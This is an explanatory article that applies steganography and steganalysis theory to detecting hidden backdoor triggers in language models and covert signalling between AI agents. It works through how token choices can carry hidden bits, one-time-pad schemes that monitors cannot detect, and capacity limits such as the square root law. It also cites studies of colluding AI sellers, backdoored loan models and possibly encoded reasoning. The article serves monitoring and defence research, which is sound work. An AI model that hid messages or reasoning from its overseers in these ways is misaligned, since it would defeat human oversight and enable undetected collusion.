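# What steganalysis theory says about detecting hidden triggers and covert signalling by AI models

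## How can a trigger or a message between AI models be a hidden channel?

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something ordinary so that only the intended recipient notices it. Steganalysis is the practice of examining letters, pictures, files or texts for hidden messages. Anderson and Petitcolas recount in *On the Limits of Steganography* (1998) that the ancient Greeks learned of Xerxes' hostile intentions from a message underneath the wax of a writing tablet. Cryptographers have built a mathematical theory of the subject since the 1980s, and AI security researchers now apply it to language models.

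A company may deploy a model in which somebody has planted a secret behaviour, and the input that triggers it may look like any other input. Two AI models that exchange messages in plain English may also pass each other something that the people reading those messages do not see. Both cases can be treated as hidden channels, and whoever inspects the traffic would like to know whether inspection can detect them.

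Steganography hides the existence of a message, while encryption hides only its content. Anyone who handles an encrypted letter can see that it is encrypted, and that alone may harm the sender. Anderson and Petitcolas give the example of a soldier who exchanges enciphered messages with a hostile government, which is incriminating even if nobody else can read them. They also mention a British police force which found that criminals reacted to the mere presence of encrypted radio signals nearby. A careful sender encrypts the message first and then hides the result, so a monitor who finds the hidden material may still be unable to read it.

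### The prisoners' problem

Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, gave steganography its standard example in 1983. Two accomplices in widely separated prison cells can communicate only through messages carried by the warden's agents. The warden allows this on condition that he can read everything, and he hopes to fool one of the prisoners with a forged or altered message. The prisoners accept because they need to coordinate an escape, so they have to hide their plans in messages he can read. *Provably Secure Steganography*, by Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, adds a penalty in which both prisoners go into solitary confinement if the warden detects any code or cipher. The warden can therefore defeat the plan without reading the hidden message, as long as he is confident that one exists.

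The story came from a classified problem, the verification of nuclear arms treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's facilities that would report, for instance, how many missiles were there but not where they were. The country hosting a sensor would insist on reading all its transmissions. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) uses a one-bit example to show how the sensor could still smuggle information out. The host decrypts every transmission with its key and checks that the result is the message it expected. Suppose, though, that every message has two different encrypted forms that both decrypt to it. The host finds the expected message whichever form arrives, and the message itself conceals nothing. But the receiver can tell the two forms apart, and learns one extra bit from which one the sender used.

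In very different kinds of hidden channel, the sender has several things it could send that the monitor treats as equally acceptable, and the choice among them carries information.

The vocabulary comes largely from the first international workshop on information hiding, held in the 1990s. The *monitor* is whoever inspects the traffic for hidden messages (the older literature says "warden"). A *cover* is an innocent input or output of the kind the monitor expects to see, such as an ordinary letter between prisoners. A *stego object* is an input or output that carries a hidden message. That message is the *payload*, measured in bits, and the *key* is secret information that lets the receiver recognise or read it.

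Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) give a toy example in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*. Eight words have lengths of 4, 3, 5, 3, 4, 4, 3 and 5 letters. Writing 0 for each even length and 1 for each odd length gives 01110011, the standard computer code for the letter "s". The eight words are the stego object, and the payload is eight bits long. The rule about odd and even lengths serves as a poor key, because anybody who guesses it can read the message. Anderson and Petitcolas hold hiding methods to the stricter standard that Auguste Kerckhoffs set for ciphers in 1883, which is that security must depend on the key alone, even if the monitor knows the method.

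A *passive monitor* only inspects messages, while an *active monitor* may also alter them. Wartime postal censors were active monitors. They crossed out long strings of digits, shifted the hands of watches in shipments and rephrased telegrams. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" The change had kept the telegram's meaning, but the reply suggests that the signal was in the wording.

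### How a language model leaves room for a message

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes, from all the text so far, a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "The market this morning looks", a model might give "steady" a probability of 0.30, "calm" 0.28 and "quiet" 0.12, with the rest spread thinly over thousands of other tokens. *Synchronized Logit Steering* (2026) points out that several likely tokens can continue a text equally naturally. A reader who sees "calm" has no reason to ask why it was not "steady". The choice between such tokens could therefore carry hidden information, potentially at every word, just as the choice between Simmons's two encrypted forms could.

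Hopper and colleagues had already described innocent communication this way, as a series of draws, each from a distribution that depends on everything sent before. Their example is network traffic, where packets carry sequence numbers that go up by one. A sender who transmitted only odd-numbered packets would look suspicious even if each packet looked normal on its own, so the whole sequence has to look innocent. They also require the channel to keep some uncertainty, because a sender with only one possible continuation can't convey anything. Text from a language model fits this description almost exactly, so the older theory applies with little change, including its use of relative entropy, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

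*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) gives a simple example of covert signalling. In a simulated market, three sellers and three buyers, all AI agents, trade for ten simulated hours, and each seller may send the other sellers one message an hour. Two sellers have a private instruction. If a message from one of them begins with S, the other should hold its asking price, and if it begins with L, the other should lower it. Each message carries one hidden bit, but everybody else reads an ordinary remark about the market. Denamganaï devised the code and gave it to the agents, so the experiment demonstrates covert signalling but provides no evidence that models invent such codes unprompted.

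### Backdoors and triggers

A *backdoor* is planted behaviour that a model shows only on certain inputs. A *trigger* is an input, or a feature of one, that activates the backdoor. The *trigger rule* is the function inside the model that determines whether an input is a trigger. Some papers call it the verifier.

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) imagine a bank that hires a consultancy to build a model for judging loan applications. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the consultancy has also made the model approve any application with certain small alterations, for example to the salary or address, so the consultancy can now sell approvals. The backdoor is the behaviour "approve regardless", the trigger is the altered salary figure, and the trigger rule is the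 part of the model that checks that figure. Kalavasis and colleagues compare the secret to a password. In the crudest version, the password sits openly in the model's code, where anyone who reads the code will find it.

How much of the model the bank can see therefore matters. With *black-box access*, it sees only the model's inputs and outputs, and could find the trigger only by luck. With *white-box access*, it also sees the weights (the numbers learned in training) and the internal activations (the values the model computes while producing an answer).

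An attacker can plant a backdoor through training data, without writing a trigger rule by hand. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), traces the first such attack to 2017, when Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of a classifier's training images and changed their labels to a chosen class. The classifier learned the association and afterwards put any image with the patch into that class. Later work used physical sunglasses and earrings as triggers for a face recognition system. In these cases training produced the trigger rule, so no separate line of code contains it.

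### The two problems side by side

A trigger is a message to the backdoored model from whoever writes the input. It has to pass as an ordinary input, and the model has to recognise it.

| Prisoners' problem | Trigger for a backdoor | Covert signalling between models |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Whoever writes the input | An AI model |
| Receiver | The backdoored model | Another AI model, or the same one at a later step |
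| Cover | An ordinary input | An ordinary message or other output |
| Stego object | An input that contains the trigger | An output that carries a hidden message |
| Key | The trigger rule | A shared code, instruction or other secret |
| Payload | Close to one bit ("activate") | Anything from one bit to a long text |
| Monitor | Whoever screens the inputs or vets the model | Whoever reads the traffic between models |

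The loan-application backdoor relies on tiny numerical changes to the input, which text doesn't allow because it is made of discrete words. For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues therefore use steganography, which makes the trigger literally a message hidden in the text.

The two problems differ most in the payload row. A trigger can be a single bit, which leaves very little trace in an input, and the sender may need to send it only once. Two colluding models that want to share a plan have to send much more, probably over many messages. However, a backdoored model has to contain its trigger rule, and a monitor can examine the model's internals.

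### Where the comparison breaks down

Simmons's warden can read the letters but can't examine the mind of the prisoner who receives them. A bank that has bought a loan model can examine the model itself, as can many firms that run AI agents on their own machines. The overseer in Denamganaï's market logs every prompt and can replay it to a fresh copy of the receiving model with the message reworded, to see whether the model acts differently. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) gives a general reason for watching the receiver. A hidden message is a means to some end, so its value must eventually show up in what the receiver does. The paper applies this even to a single model that is both sender and receiver, writing out its reasoning in a form that it can use later but a monitor cannot. The approach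 works only if the auditor can replay the message safely and the effects appear while the auditor is still looking.

When the hidden channel is a trigger, a monitor who owns the receiving model also has the key in some form, because the trigger rule is in the model's weights. The monitor may still be unable to find it. Kalavasis and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that some backdoors stay undetectable even with white-box access.

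The prisoners hide their messages deliberately, but a trained model may have no plan for a monitor to uncover. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a "teacher" model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on them. The student came to prefer owls too, although nobody had agreed on a code. When the work appeared in *Nature*, Nature Asia reported that it was still unclear how the numbers carry the preference. TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors run by the US intelligence agencies' research arm, similarly found that models often acquire trigger-like weaknesses without any attacker. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), calls these "natural" trojans and gives the example of a model that always associates cows with grassy backgrounds.

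Detection also depends on knowing what innocent output looks like. Hopper and colleagues assume that the warden can sample innocent messages after any history, and lacks only the key and the knowledge of whether anyone is hiding anything. Someone who inspects photographs can approximate this by collecting untouched pictures from the same kind of camera. For the reasoning that language models write out, Anwar and colleagues argue that this approach is circular, because collecting innocent examples requires already knowing which ones hide something. Normal reasoning also varies considerably between models. Anwar and colleagues quote a strangely worded passage from OpenAI's o3 model and say that it could be harmless or could be an attempt at encoded reasoning.

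Agents that use tools make this worse. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) observes that their cover is an open-ended space of messages, timings and actions, which a capable model can reshape as it goes. In principle, the theory covers all of these, since Hopper and colleagues allow a "document" to be a hard drive access or an extra half-second pause between words, but no one can supply the distribution of innocent pauses.

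### Detecting, reading, reconstructing and closing

Defeating a hidden channel can mean detecting that it exists, reading what it carries, reconstructing the rule by which it works, or closing it. These four tasks are easy to confuse, but success at one often implies little about the others.

A detector decides whether or not an object carries a hidden payload. It can make a false alarm, by flagging an innocent object, or a missed detection, by passing one that carries a payload. It doesn't need to know what the payload is. For example, some TrojAI teams looked for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model, so they could flag it as backdoored without knowing its trigger.

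Reading, or recovering the payload, can be a poor test of whether a payload is there, as Tailor and colleagues show. They had three language models hide short messages in 7,200 ordinary answers, then checked each answer with both a model told to decode it and a fixed computer program. In 168 cases the program could reconstruct a message that the decoding model had missed. The program also missed some patterns. After studying the answers, the researchers added procedures for patterns in word lengths and initial letters that the models had not been told to use, and these recovered the message in 706 answers. So an unsuccessful search does not show that a text is clean. A recoverable pattern does not by itself prove intent either, although chance is an unlikely explanation here because the added procedures found nothing in 1,500 texts paired with unrelated messages.

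A model may return the correct hidden message without decoding it. When the researchers changed one character of the hidden message in 58 texts, Gemini-3.5-Flash still returned the old message 44 times and the new one only four times, presumably because it was filling in a likely word.

Reconstructing the rule means recovering the key or something equivalent to it. Knowing the rule can make hidden messages much easier to read. When Tailor and colleagues explained to Claude-Haiku-4.5 how to extract the hidden symbols, it recovered 57 of 72 messages, up from five. A backdoor's payload is just "activate", so all the difficulty is in finding the rule. The TrojAI teams tried to do this by trigger inversion, which works backward from a model's behaviour to an input that would set the backdoor off. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests,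 though it takes a lot of computation. They think today's large language models have too many possible text inputs for traditional detection methods to work.

A monitor can close a hidden channel, that is, make it useless, without detecting it. Wartime censors sometimes deleted innocent-looking sentences at random in case one of them mattered. With copyright marks in music, it is the attacker who tries to make the hidden information useless. Anderson and Petitcolas note that everyone may know that a recording carries a mark. The attack succeeds when the mark no longer works as evidence. Detecting a channel does not by itself close it. TrojAI added the removal of backdoors to its aims in 2022, and its teams found methods that reduce the threat. However, Reese and colleagues still consider complete removal without damage to the model's normal performance an unsolved problem, and warn that a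 defender who has treated a model cannot be certain that it is clean.

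## What decides whether a hidden message can be detected?

A monitor reading a letter must decide whether somebody wrote it in the ordinary way or wrote it to carry a hidden payload. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated this choice as a hypothesis test, the standard statistical problem of deciding which of two distributions produced the data. *Public Key Steganography* finds this approach too limited but credits it as a critical first step.

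### Relative entropy

Cachin's model has two distributions. P_C gives the probability of each possible object when the traffic is innocent, and P_S gives its probability when somebody is hiding a payload. The monitor doesn't have the key, so P_S averages over all the keys and payloads the sender might have used.

Suppose a particular letter turns up twice as often in innocent traffic as in stego traffic. A monitor who sees it has 2-to-1 evidence of innocence, which is one bit on a logarithmic scale. A letter that turns up more often in stego traffic counts as negative evidence. Relative entropy is the average amount of this evidence when the traffic is in fact innocent:

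D(P_C || P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log [P_C(x) / P_S(x)]

The sum runs over every possible object x. Logarithms to base 2 give the result in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is infinite if some object that occurs in innocent traffic can never occur in stego traffic.

Cachin calls a hiding method *ε-secure* if the relative entropy is at most ε, and *perfectly secure* if it is zero. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026), a paper on hiding messages in language model output, still uses this definition.

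### From relative entropy to the monitor's errors

Any test the monitor uses ends in one of two answers, "flag" or "pass". Sorting objects into those two groups may discard evidence but never adds any, so the relative entropy between the answers is never larger than that between the objects.

Suppose innocent writers use four greetings 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, and a sender hiding a message uses them 30%, 40%, 20% and 10% of the time. The relative entropy between the two distributions is 0.042 bits. A monitor that flags only the second greeting flags 30% of innocent messages and 40% of the sender's, and the relative entropy between the resulting distributions of flagged and unflagged messages is 0.031 bits. If the monitor flags both the first and second greetings, it flags 70% of messages in each case, so the relative entropy falls to zero and the flags provide no evidence of hiding.

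The same fact limits every possible test. Let α be the probability of a false alarm and β the probability of a missed detection. The monitor then flags covers with probability α and stego objects with probability 1 − β. The relative entropy between the answers has only two terms, one for "flag" and one for "pass", and if the hiding method is ε-secure their sum cannot exceed ε:

α log [α / (1 − β)] + (1 − α) log [(1 − α) / β] ≤ ε

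A monitor who never raises a false alarm has α = 0. The first term then vanishes and the second becomes log (1/β), so with ε in bits,

β ≥ 2^(−ε)

If ε is 0.1 bits, this monitor misses at least 93% of stego objects. If it accepts false alarms on 5% of covers, the full inequality implies that it still misses at least about 83%. At ε = 0 the inequality gives α = 1 − β, so the monitor flags covers exactly as often as stego objects and does no better than random guessing.

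Sometimes a monitor can do as well as the bound allows. For example, suppose a hiding program leaves a malformed header in half of the picture files it produces, and the rest look exactly like untouched files. The program produces each ordinary picture with half the probability that innocent traffic does, so the relative entropy is one bit. A monitor who flags only malformed files never accuses an innocent sender and misses half of the stego files, which matches the bound of 2^(−1). More often the monitor does worse. If everything the sender transmits could also have come from an innocent person, a monitor who allows no false alarms can never flag anything.

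Anwar and colleagues express the limit as accuracy instead. When half of the objects are stego, the best possible monitor is right with probability (1 + TV)/2. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most the square root of half the relative entropy in nats. A relative entropy of 0.02 nats therefore limits the monitor to at most 55% accuracy.

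Anwar and colleagues reverse the relative entropy to D(P_S || P_C), which averages over stego traffic. Perfect security (ε = 0) means the same thing in both versions, but other values of ε may not. In the malformed-header example, Cachin's version gives one bit, while the reversed version gives infinity because innocent traffic never contains a malformed file. A claim that a method is "0.1-secure" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version was used.

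### How evidence adds up

Most hidden channels carry more than one message. If the messages are independent, the probability of a batch is the product of the individual probabilities. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum, so n observations give n times the relative entropy of one. Blahut's *Hypothesis Testing and Information Theory* (1974) developed the theory of hypothesis tests around relative entropy long before Cachin applied it to steganography. The central result is Stein's lemma, which TU Berlin's *Applications to Error Probability Analysis* explains. If the monitor fixes the false-alarm rate, the probability of a miss shrinks roughly as e^(−nD), where D is the relative entropy per observation in nats. The monitor can use this to estimate how many observations a reliable test needs.

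Take a feature that is either present or absent in each message, such as an even number of words. Suppose it appears in 50% of covers and 51% of stego objects. Then

D = 0.5 ln (0.50/0.51) + 0.5 ln (0.50/0.49) ≈ 0.0002 nats

With a total variation distance of 0.01, the monitor's best guess from one message is right only 50.5% of the time. To reach a confident verdict, say odds of 100 to 1, the monitor needs ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, of evidence. At 0.0002 nats per message, it needs roughly 23,000 messages.

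That figure is an average, and an individual batch can be misleading. In a batch of 23,000, the monitor expects 11,500 messages with the feature if all are innocent and 11,730 if all are stego objects, but chance moves the count by about 76 in a typical batch. A monitor who sets the threshold halfway between the two expected counts gets about 6% of batches wrong. Reducing the rates of false alarms and missed detections to 1% each takes about 54,000 messages.

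| Messages observed | Average evidence (nats) | Accuracy of the best test, if half of the batches are stego |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 50.5% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 62% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 84% |
| 23,000 | 4.6 | 94% |
| 54,000 | 10.8 | 99% |

A monitor who thinks hiding is rare needs even stronger evidence. If only one sender in a thousand is hiding anything, evidence that favors hiding by 100 to 1 raises the probability that a particular sender is hiding something to only about 9%.

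The cruder the code, the fewer messages a monitor needs to detect it. The colluding sellers in Denamganaï's simulated market began each coded message with S or L. If 15% of ordinary market messages began with one of those letters (an invented figure), three coded messages in a row would give the monitor odds of about 300 to 1 in favour of a code. This assumes the monitor thinks to check first letters, as Cachin's monitor would, because it knows the method and lacks only the key.

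Evidence accumulates across messages, so if two models collude for months, even a slight bias in their messages will eventually become detectable. (How much they can hide before then is a question of capacity.) A trigger sent only once gives the monitor a single input to judge. If the trigger changes the probabilities as little as the feature above does, no test of that input will be much better than a guess.

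### Perfect security with a one-time pad

If the relative entropy is exactly zero, no amount of traffic helps the monitor, because n times zero is zero. The one-time pad, a cipher that combines each bit of a message with a fresh random bit of key, shows that zero relative entropy is possible even when the monitor knows the method.

Suppose an innocent writer tosses a fair coin to decide whether to open each message with "Hello" or "Hi". A covert sender shares a long key of random bits with the receiver and sends one payload bit per message. The sender writes "Hello" if the payload bit equals the next key bit and "Hi" if it differs. The receiver uses the same key bit to recover the payload bit.

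The monitor may know all of this, but each key bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. So whatever the payload is, each greeting is equally likely to be "Hello" or "Hi", independently of the others, and P_S is the same as P_C. A monitor who sees "Hi" learns only that, if there is a payload, its bit differs from the key bit.

The sender must use each key bit only once. If the sender masks two payload bits with the same key bit, the two greetings match whenever the payload bits match. Greetings chosen by coin toss match half the time, but payload bits from an ordinary text may match more or less often, so the monitor can start to gather evidence by comparing the two positions. Perfect security of this kind therefore requires a key as long as everything the two parties will ever hide.

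The scheme also requires the two words to be equally likely, because masked payload bits pick each one 50% of the time. Perfect security requires the sender to match the probabilities of innocent software exactly. In the earlier example of a language model continuing a sentence, "steady" had a probability of 0.30 and "calm" 0.28, so innocent software choosing between them would pick "steady" 51.7% of the time. This difference gives a monitor about 0.0006 nats of evidence per choice, which on average would add up to 100-to-1 evidence after some 7,700 such choices.

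Papers seem to disagree about whether the two parties need a shared secret, mainly because they make different assumptions about the payload. *Perfectly Secure Steganography* says the key plays a fundamental role in making the two distributions identical, and *Public Key Steganography* says secure hiding is impossible without a shared secret in frameworks like Cachin's. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) describes perfectly secure methods that need no shared secret, but they require a payload that already looks like random noise. If the sender above had such a payload, its bits could choose the greetings directly. The monitor could read those bits, but would find random-looking bits in innocent messages too. However, a payload that means something to the receiver and looks like noise to everybody else has normally been encrypted, so the parties usually still need a key for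 that step.

### What the model takes for granted

Cachin's monitor knows the cover distribution. In the example of the 51% feature, the test works only if the monitor is right that the innocent rate is 50%. If people change their habits and the innocent rate rises to 51%, the same test will flag all of them, with more confidence the more they write. Real monitors have to estimate the distribution, and for some AI systems they may have no innocent examples to estimate it from.

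The bound also assumes a passive monitor, so it limits only what anyone can conclude from looking at the object. A monitor who rewords messages before passing them on, or who watches what the recipient does next, might defeat even a perfectly secure channel.

Cachin also sets no limit on the monitor's computing power. A method proven secure under this assumption is therefore secure against every real monitor, but a method that fails Cachin's test may still be safe in practice. Suppose covers are strings of a million random bits. The sender wants to hide an English text of that length but has only a 128-bit key, and uses a cipher to stretch the key into a million random-looking bits that mask the text. Most million-bit strings cannot come from any combination of a 128-bit key and an English text, so the relative entropy is infinite, the worst possible result by Cachin's measure. A monitor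 with unlimited computing power could try all 2^128 keys and check whether any of them produced English, but no real monitor could finish that search.

Hopper and colleagues wrote in 2002 that information-theoretic models of steganography are limited in the same way as information-theoretic cryptography. They proposed requiring only computational security, which means that no feasible computation can distinguish the distribution of ordinary messages from that of messages with hidden content.

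### Messages that depend on earlier messages

Hopper and colleagues also object that the information-theoretic work assumes too restrictive a model of innocent communication. They point out that Cachin's provably secure construction relies on every ordering of the covers being equally likely. *Perfectly Secure Steganography* likewise treats the cover as a series of independent draws from one distribution. In real communication, each message depends on the ones before it.

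The order of messages can contain nearly all the evidence. For example, a writer might use exclamation marks in half of all messages, but in long runs, so that each message matches the one before it 90% of the time. A sender imitates this writer and lets the bits of a one-time pad decide which messages get an exclamation mark. The sender also uses them in half of all messages, so a monitor who counts exclamation marks will find nothing even after a million messages. But the sender's messages match the ones before them only 50% of the time, so a monitor who checks for matches gains about 0.37 nats of evidence per message and has 4.6 nats after about thirteen.

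Under Hopper and colleagues' history-dependent definition, the sender has to imitate at every step C_h, the distribution of the next innocent message after a history h. In their 2002 version, each bit also carries a timestamp, so a monitor can examine the delay between two emails as well as their contents.

Cachin's bound on the monitor's errors still holds when messages depend on one another, because the formula for relative entropy does not require independence. A monitor can treat a whole conversation as a single object x. The total relative entropy is then the sum, over all the messages, of the average relative entropy of each message given its history, and the bound applies to that total. Dependence between messages is a problem for particular hiding methods, whose security proofs hold only for independent covers. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* extends perfect security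 to covers with finite memory, where each item depends on a limited number of earlier ones. This still does not include ordinary writing, in which a name from the first page may return on the fiftieth.

A definition based on histories gives the monitor more to look for, but it also requires the monitor to know much more than how often each greeting or punctuation mark occurs. Hopper and colleagues even consider a monitor who can look up the exact probability of any sequence. Nobody can get these probabilities by counting sequences in old letters, because a long conversation hardly ever repeats word for word. For text from a language model, however, someone with the same model, the same settings and the full text so far, including the prompt, can calculate C_h directly.

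## How much can be hidden before it shows?

A sender with perfect security can keep hiding bits for as long as the conversation lasts. The only limit on the payload is the entropy of the covers, the average amount of information in an innocent choice. The four greetings that innocent writers use 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time have an entropy of 1.85 bits, so a perfect sender could hide up to about 1,850 bits in a thousand greetings and 185,000 bits in a hundred thousand.

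*Perfectly Secure Steganography* calculates how much a sender can hide in a series of fair coin tosses. Against a passive monitor, the limit is one bit per toss. It falls to half a bit if the sender has to start from a given series and may change at most 11% of it, or if the sender may change anything but an active monitor flips 11% of the tosses on the way. In all three cases, the amount that can be hidden grows in proportion to the number of tosses.

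Several constructions achieve perfect security for a sender who knows the cover distribution exactly. In *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, Ker (2010) doubts that anyone knows the distribution of real covers this well, and asks how we could ever tell that a real system was perfect. When the match to real covers is imperfect, the safe payload usually grows only with the square root of the traffic.

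### The square root law

Suppose innocent writers end 20% of their messages with "Thanks", independently of one another. A covert sender secretly picks some messages to carry one bit each, and writes the rest normally. Ending a chosen message with "Thanks" means 1, and leaving it out means 0. The bits are encrypted, so they are 1 half the time, and the chosen messages end with "Thanks" 50% of the time.

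If the sender hides 100 bits in 10,000 messages, the monitor can expect 2,030 uses of "Thanks" instead of 2,000. Chance alone typically moves the count by about 40, so the best test is right only about 65% of the time (if half of all batches contain hidden bits). If the sender keeps using 1% of messages until there are a million, the expected excess grows 100 times, to 3,000, but the chance variation grows only 10 times, to about 400. The monitor is then right 99.99% of the time. To keep the monitor at 65%, the sender can hide only 1,000 bits in the million messages, which is 10 times the payload in 100 times the traffic.

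Relative entropy gives the same result for any feature. Let p(x) be the probability that an innocent element of the traffic takes the value x, and q(x) the probability for an element that carries payload. If the sender uses a fraction b of the elements, the monitor sees x with probability

(1 − b) p(x) + b q(x) = p(x) (1 + b [q(x) − p(x)] / p(x))

The relative entropy per element is the innocent average of −ln(1 + u), where u is the second term in the bracket. For small u this is about −u + u²/2. The average of u is zero, because whatever some values gain in probability the others lose. Only the squared part remains, and for n elements it adds up to

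D ≈ n b² I / 2, where I = Σ [q(x) − p(x)]² / p(x)

I, the Fisher information, measures how sharply the distribution changes when the sender begins to use a small fraction of the elements. It gives most weight to changes in values that innocent people rarely produce. For the "Thanks" code, I is 0.3²/0.2 + 0.3²/0.8, or about 0.56. With 10,000 messages and b = 0.01, D is 0.28 nats.

D stays bounded only if n b² does, so b can be at most a constant divided by √n. The number of elements that carry payload, n b, can then grow no faster than √n. Filler (2011), in *Imperfect Stegosystems*, proves two results for covers made of independent bits. If n b grows faster than √n, a monitor who only counts will eventually make almost no errors. If it grows more slowly, every possible test ends up close to guessing.

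| Messages | Most a perfect sender could hide with "Thanks" | Payload that keeps the monitor at 65% | Share of messages used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7,200 bits | 100 bits | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 720,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 0.1% |
| 100,000,000 | 72 million bits | 10,000 bits | 0.01% |

The lower the Fisher information, *I*, the more a sender can hide at the same risk of detection. If innocent writers ended 40% of their messages with "Thanks", *I* would be 0.04, and the sender could hide nearly four times as much at the same risk. *Fisher Information Determines Capacity of ε-Secure Steganography* (Filler and Fridrich, 2009) uses Fisher information to compare ways of hiding data in images. Ker suggests measuring capacity in bits per square root of the number of pixels instead of bits per pixel.

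The choice of which elements to change can also carry information, which raises the limit from about √n bits to about √n log n. In the example, 100 times more traffic might then allow 15 times more payload. But Ker showed in 2009 that the law holds only if the key grows at least in proportion to the payload, because otherwise a monitor with unlimited computing power could try every key.

### From theorem to photographs

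Ross Anderson argued in 1996 that a monitor with more covertext can estimate its statistics better, so the safe rate of hiding must fall and "might even tend to zero". Ker conjectured a square root law in 2005 and proved it the next year, in work published in 2007. His proof covers *batch steganography*, in which the sender divides a payload among many covers, and *pooled steganalysis*, in which the monitor combines the evidence from all the covers into one verdict. Ker found that, under mild conditions, the total payload that can be hidden safely grows with the square root of the number of covers.

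That proof assumes that the covers are independent, so it doesn't apply to a single photograph treated as a batch of small blocks, where neighbouring blocks of sky resemble each other. Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, therefore extended the law to Markov chains, in which each element depends on the one before it. They still assume that the sender changes each element independently. Real photographs are more complicated than any of these models, so whether the law describes them has to be tested empirically.

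*The square root law of steganographic capacity*, by Ker and three colleagues, tested the law on three real hiding methods in 2008. Filler reprints their result for F5, which hides data in JPEG files by altering the numbers that encode the picture. For each image size, they searched for the largest payload that left a trained detector with a fixed error rate. At a 10% error rate, the payload grew as the image size to the power 0.532, and at 25% the exponent was 0.535. The plain square root law predicts an exponent of 0.5, and a perfect sender would have an exponent of 1. At 0.53, making the image 100 times as large allows about 11.5 times the payload.

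In *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography*, a student project at Oxford, Vlasov (2019) repeated the experiment with newer hiding methods and detectors on two large sets of images. The law still held, and √n log n also appeared to fit. However, *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) finds the law "not usable as it is", because a smooth picture is much less secure than a textured one of the same size.

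The same objection applies to batches, where some covers may hide data much better than others. Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025), in *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*, studied senders who use their own detector to decide how to divide a payload among 16 to 4,096 photographs. When sender and monitor had the same detector, the safe payload grew as the number of photographs raised to a power of roughly 0.8 to 0.85. At that rate, 100 times as many photographs can carry roughly 40 to 50 times as much payload, compared with 10 times under the square root law.

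Dworetzky and Fridrich attribute this to a supply of images whose detector scores hardly change when data is hidden in them. Ker's 2017 proof of a square root law for senders who adapt to an image's content brought the theory closer to practice, but it assumes there is no substantial supply of places where data can be hidden with almost no added risk of detection. That assumption is reasonable for single pixels but apparently wrong for whole images as a detector scores them. The high exponents could still reflect weaknesses in these four detectors, since a better one might detect data in the same images. Dworetzky and Fridrich also leave open whether other collections of images behave this way.

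The exponent usually fell when the two sides had different detectors, sometimes even when the monitor's was worse. It fell to 0.5 in one pairing, and to as low as 0.13 when the sender trusted a poor detector too much. The paper advises the monitor to keep its detector secret and make it different from any the sender is likely to have.

### The same limit in radio

Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, found a square root law for covert radio. Their sender transmits so quietly that a listening monitor may take the signal for background noise. If the noise at the monitor's receiver has power σ² and the signal has power P, the relative entropy over n uses of the channel is about

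D ≈ n P² / (4σ⁴)

This again depends on the square of what the sender adds, so P has to shrink in proportion to 1/√n. At low power, the number of bits that get through per use is roughly proportional to P. The total is then proportional to n × 1/√n, or √n, so it grows without limit even though the rate per use falls towards zero.

Bash and colleagues also prove that if a sender tries to exceed √n, either the intended receiver cannot decode the message reliably or the monitor detects the transmission. The monitor needs only a simple meter that measures average power, and doesn't need to know the code. The extra factor of log n disappears here because the receiver's channel is noisy too, so the sender has to use some capacity to correct errors.

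Different papers give valid proofs of different limits: √n, √n log n and n. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) attributes the difference to disagreement about which ways of hiding messages are realistic. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) gives the more specific reason that the square root law of steganography applies to a sender who alters an existing cover and disturbs its statistics. A sender who can write the cover freely may hide an amount proportional to n, even from a monitor who knows the cover distribution. An AI model writes its own messages, so the square root law limits it only if hiding something makes its output deviate from its usual distribution.

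### What a monitor gains by pooling logs

For a channel that does deviate, the law is a strong reason to keep logs and analyse them together. Suppose 100 agents each hide 100 bits in 10,000 messages with the "Thanks" code. A monitor who judges each agent separately is right about 65% of the time. A monitor who adds up the counts has a million messages with 10,000 hidden bits, and can tell whether the group is signalling with 99.99% accuracy. The same arithmetic applies to one agent that hides 100 bits in 10,000 messages every day for 100 days.

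A sender who signals at a higher rate gets fewer bits through before the monitor can detect the signalling reliably. At one payload bit per hundred messages, the monitor needs about 390,000 messages to bring false alarms and missed detections down to 1% each, and by then the sender has passed about 3,900 bits. At one bit per ten messages, the monitor needs about 4,000 messages, and the sender has passed only about 400 bits.

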